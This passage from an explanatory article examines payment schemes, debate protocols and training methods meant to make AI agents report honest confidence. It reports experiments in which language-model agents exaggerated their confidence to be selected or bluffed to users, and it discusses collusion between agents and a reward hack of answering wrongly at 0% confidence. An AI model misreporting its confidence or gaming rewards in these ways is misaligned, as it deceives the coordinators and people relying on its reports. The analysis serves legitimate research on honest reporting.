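The mayor doesn't have to reveal her cutoff, since she can promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from her eventual decision. But she has to know the size of that gain. If the kickback is worth 0.05 more than she thinks, on a scale where the Brier penalty runs from 0 to 1, a forecaster near the cutoff can still profit from exaggerating by up to √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway may also decline to report, to avoid the deduction and keep the kickback. This is less of a problem with AI agents, because their operators can usually require a report.

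### Charging for the place

Zhou and colleagues adapted this rule to agents that compete for a coordinator's attention. They call it compensated proper scoring. They also propose the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, which adds two terms. A selected agent receives a credit if its contribution turns out to be right and pays a charge for the agents it displaced. The charge is the total value that the other agents, by their own reports, would have contributed without the selected agent, minus what they contribute with it.

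Suppose agents A, B and C compete for one place and believe that their contributions have a 70%, 60% and 40% chance of being right, respectively. Being selected is worth 1 to an agent, and the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. If A and C report honestly, B loses to A by reporting its actual belief of 60% but wins by reporting 71%.

| B's expected payoff | B states 60% | B states 71% |
|---|---|---|
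| Benefit of selection | 0 | +1 |
| Deduction of that benefit | 0 | −1 |
| Credit for being right | 0 | +0.60 |
| Charge for displacing A | 0 | −0.70 |
| Score | 0.7600 | 0.7479 |
| **Total with a plain Brier score** (benefit and score) | 0.7600 | 1.7479 |
| **Total with compensated scoring** (deduction added) | 0.7600 | 0.7479 |
| **Total with pivot scoring** (all terms) | 0.7600 | 0.6479 |

B does best by telling the truth under both schemes, but by lying it loses only 0.0121 under compensated scoring, compared with 0.1121 under pivot scoring. The extra 0.10 is the gap between A's chance of being right and B's, which is the harm B does by taking A's place. This extra penalty shrinks in proportion to the gap, whereas the Brier penalty shrinks with the square of the exaggeration, so pivot scoring deters small lies near the cutoff much better.

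The score is still necessary because without it, B would earn the same from any report below 70%. The coordinator would select the right agent but couldn't trust B's reports. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated cases near a cutoff, the range of equally profitable reports averaged 46 points.

Under either scheme, each agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. The coordinator can check a random share of the answers instead of all of them, and divide the credit and score by the probability of a check, which leaves the average payment unchanged. It must draw that share from all contributions, including those it rejected, and without regard to the reports.

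### What happened when models saw the payoffs

Zhou and colleagues tested both schemes on the six agents and 200 search queries from their frozen-belief experiment. Each agent saw its recorded confidence, the competing reports and a description of the payoff. It could also use the payoff-listing tool, which didn't mark the best report.

| | Plain Brier score | Compensated scoring | Pivot scoring |
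|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from recorded confidence (0 to 1) | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection and order as honest reports | 0.0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports with the highest available payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Brier score of the reports | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

The improvement is very large and can't be due to the tool, because agents had the same tool under the plain Brier score and mostly used it to exaggerate. But the task was fairly easy, since an agent only had to read a list of payoffs and pick the largest. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the new schemes without the tool, so we don't know whether a model would report honestly after only reading a description of them. One reason for caution is that the students made more false reports when they saw the details of a proper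 score.

The payment schemes removed most of the misreporting but left the miscalibration unchanged. The agents were honest only in the sense that they repeated their recorded confidence, which was already poorly calibrated.

The models found compensated scoring easier to follow, but pivot scoring tolerates more mistakes. When a program chose the reports using payoff estimates with random errors (a standard deviation of 0.05), the errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under pivot scoring. Compensated scoring came close to pivot scoring only when its score was weighted about eight times as heavily, which would also multiply the variance that checking adds to that score by 64.

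### Where the payments fail

Both schemes cancel only the gains that the coordinator knows about. Suppose B's developer earns an extra 0.05 from advertising whenever the coordinator selects B. The lie in the example then becomes profitable under compensated scoring but not under pivot scoring. If A's chance were 61% instead of 70%, B could win by stating 62% and would lose only 0.0104 under pivot scoring, so the advertising money would make the lie profitable there too. When the coordinator misjudged the benefit by 5% in simulations, the share of queries with the correct selection fell from 100% to 46.5% under pivot scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring.

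Zhou and colleagues also leave collusion unsolved, and the pivot charge can make it profitable. When both agents report honestly, A wins and pays 0.60, because B would otherwise have had the place. If B lowers its report to 40%, A pays only 0.40. A saves 0.20 and B's expected score falls by 0.04, so a developer that owns both agents gains 0.16. Compensated scoring avoids this form of collusion because no agent's payment depends on another's report once the benefit cancels out.

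Payments also become erratic if the coordinator checks few outcomes. At a checking rate of 10%, an honest B that turns out to be right receives 8.4 if checked and nothing otherwise. Compared with full checking, the variance of payments was 15 times as high on the search task and 30 times as high on a second task, diagnosing database faults. The coordinator checked nobody in more than half the rounds. The proof of honesty assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, so it doesn't cover an agent that dislikes this risk.

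It is also unclear what a payment means to a language model. In these experiments, the payment was only a description in a prompt. In a market where developers keep the money, payments would instead give developers a reason to train honest agents, which is a slower and less certain way to get honest reports.

### Committing in advance or separating the roles

Lovén and colleagues consider an agent that needs approval before it acts, and describe two ways to keep its reports honest without compensation. In the first, the overseer fixes a list of tasks that the agent may do alone. The agent does a listed task if its honest estimate of its chance of success reaches the required level, and passes everything else to a person or a more capable model. Good work still gets done, but the agent gives up some autonomy and someone has to pay for the person or model that takes over.

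Under this solution, the agent would still gain by inflating its confidence on a listed task, so Lovén and colleagues assume that a verifier blocks any departure from the agreed policy. But a verifier that could recognise an inflated number on a single task would already have solved most of the problem. The rule is easier to enforce if the decision depends only on the list, because the confidence number then has no effect. However, the overseer also loses any warning that a task on the list is unusually hard.

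The second solution is to have one component do the work and a separate critic state the confidence. The developer trains the critic only for calibration, not for getting work approved, so the critic has no incentive to overstate confidence. The overseer doesn't need to enforce honesty, but the tasks that the critic rejects go undone unless someone else does them.

A critic must know as much about the task as the agent doing it, and small errors in its estimates have a larger effect than is apparent from its calibration score. Suppose tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the critic's estimates have a typical error of 5 points. Its Brier score worsens by only 0.0025, but it wrongly approves about 2% of all tasks. Halving the error would cut the increase in Brier score by three quarters but the wrongful approvals by only half.

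Lovén and colleagues' proof also leaves out how the critic learns about the work. If the critic reads the agent's own account, an agent that benefits from approval can make that account more reassuring. The critic's report would then be inflated, even though the critic reports its belief honestly. Letting the critic run tests or inspect the evidence itself would reduce this risk.

### Hiding the number

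If a debater's stated confidence could intimidate its opponent, the simplest remedy is to show it only to the judge or the researchers. The debater then can't gain anything from the opponent's reaction. But it may still have an incentive to impress whoever sees the report, and hiding the report from the opponent won't correct a belief that shifted while the debater was preparing its case.

Hiding the decision rule from the expert is a weaker alternative. Boutilier points out that an expert that doesn't know the cutoff has less reason to misreport, because it can't tell which exaggeration would change the decision. But it still has some reason to misreport if it can guess roughly where the cutoff is.

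Hiding an agent's confidence reports does more harm when the other party needs them. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, honest reports would raise the user's earnings by a quarter, and she would lose that gain if they were hidden. But trusting an agent that bluffed as often as the tested model would leave her slightly worse off than having no agent. Hiding the reports would therefore cost her nothing unless something else had already made them honest.

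Hiding confidence also deprives partners in a cooperative debate of useful information. Zhu and colleagues note that people show uncertainty through tone and facial expressions as well as words, while language models in a text debate have only words. The models they trained did slightly better when they could exchange calibrated numbers. A system could show confidence to partners and withhold it from rivals, provided that no agent is both. If the agents share a task but compete for selection, the coordinator could reveal the numbers only after making its choice, so that they would help with later work but not with the choice.

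### Letting the opponent challenge the probabilities

An opponent can also check a stated probability instead of being its target. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 60% chance and the prover says this is too low. The prover then breaks the claim into parts, and the estimator's probabilities for the parts imply that the claim is 80% likely. On average, the prover wins 0.20 times the round's weight, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover had said 60% was too high, it would have lost that amount instead. The prover then picks one of the parts and the process repeats, with larger stakes each time, until the claim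 is simple enough for a human to judge. An estimator that misstates a probability therefore loses if the prover can tell whether it is too high or too low.

The protocol is meant to stop a debater from hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. For example, a debater could falsely claim that a huge number is prime, split the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible. In earlier forms of debate, the opponent had to say which range contained a factor. In this protocol, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a high probability while stating that they are almost certainly not all true.

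Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, against any fixed prover, an estimator can find probabilities whose errors the prover can't exploit by more than a small amount on average. This takes more computation than the prover uses, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of parts in each step, so that number has to stay small. For an honest prover to win, two further assumptions are necessary:

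- The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly.
- The argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the conclusion.

A conclusion that rests on most of a large set of studies can be stable, because a few flawed studies won't overturn it. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails is unstable, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to certainty that the conclusion is wrong. The estimator can defeat unstable arguments even when they are correct. If both assumptions hold on nearly all questions and the prover fixes its strategy before the estimator responds, the prover's best strategy gives the right answer nearly every time.

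This comes close to guaranteeing honest estimates, but not all the way. Suppose that in the last round the estimator believes the probability is 60% and knows that the prover mistakenly believes it is 80%. If the estimator states 60%, it breaks even on average. If it states 79%, the prover calls the number too low, and the estimator expects to win 0.19. The payments push the estimator toward numbers that the prover can't fault, and these match its own belief only if it can't predict the prover's mistakes.

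The work is entirely theoretical and has not yet shown that language models trained under the protocol would state honest probabilities. The training signal could be weak, since the guaranteed reward for a right answer shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

### Training the model to report calibrated confidence

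Developers can also train a model with a proper score so that it learns to state calibrated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions with the logarithmic score. After the model answered a question, the researchers kept the answer fixed and rewarded only the confidence. Calibration improved substantially, and the improvement carried over to commonsense and medical questions without further training.

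A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Keeping the answer fixed prevents this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes this risk and sets out conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained answers and confidence together with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. For an answer with a chance p of being right, honestly reported, the expected reward is

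p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. The logarithmic score doesn't guarantee this when combined with the same reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, honestly reported at 50% confidence, then earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence earns 0.

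The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The table compares their method with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers.

| | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
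| Accuracy on six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE on six other question sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model became almost perfectly calibrated on the kind of question it had trained on, with hardly any loss of accuracy. On the other six sets, its calibration error was still large, at 0.21, but less than half of what ordinary training produced.

The choice of penalty matters as much here as in a prompt. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference between a model's confidence and the outcome. As calculated earlier, that penalty isn't proper and can reward the overconfidence it is meant to prevent.

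Both training experiments tested the models on new questions, but the results don't show whether calibration would survive once a high number earned the model something. Damani and colleagues also had a program use the stated confidence to choose among several answers, and accuracy improved, but training gave the model no reward for having its answer chosen. A model might have learned to state its belief in any situation, or only when a prompt looks like a quiz. According to Lovén and colleagues' analysis, stated confidence would rise again if developers later added a reward for approval, even if they kept the Brier score.

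Making agents' beliefs more accurate doesn't remove the incentive to misreport them either. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, agents discussed their confidence, which lowered their Brier score from 0.414 to 0.198. A program then chose each agent's most profitable report under a plain Brier score plus a benefit for being selected. These reports differed from the improved beliefs by 22 points on average, and the coordinator made the same selection as it would have from honest reports on only 2.5% of the queries. Under pivot scoring, the program's reports matched the improved beliefs exactly.
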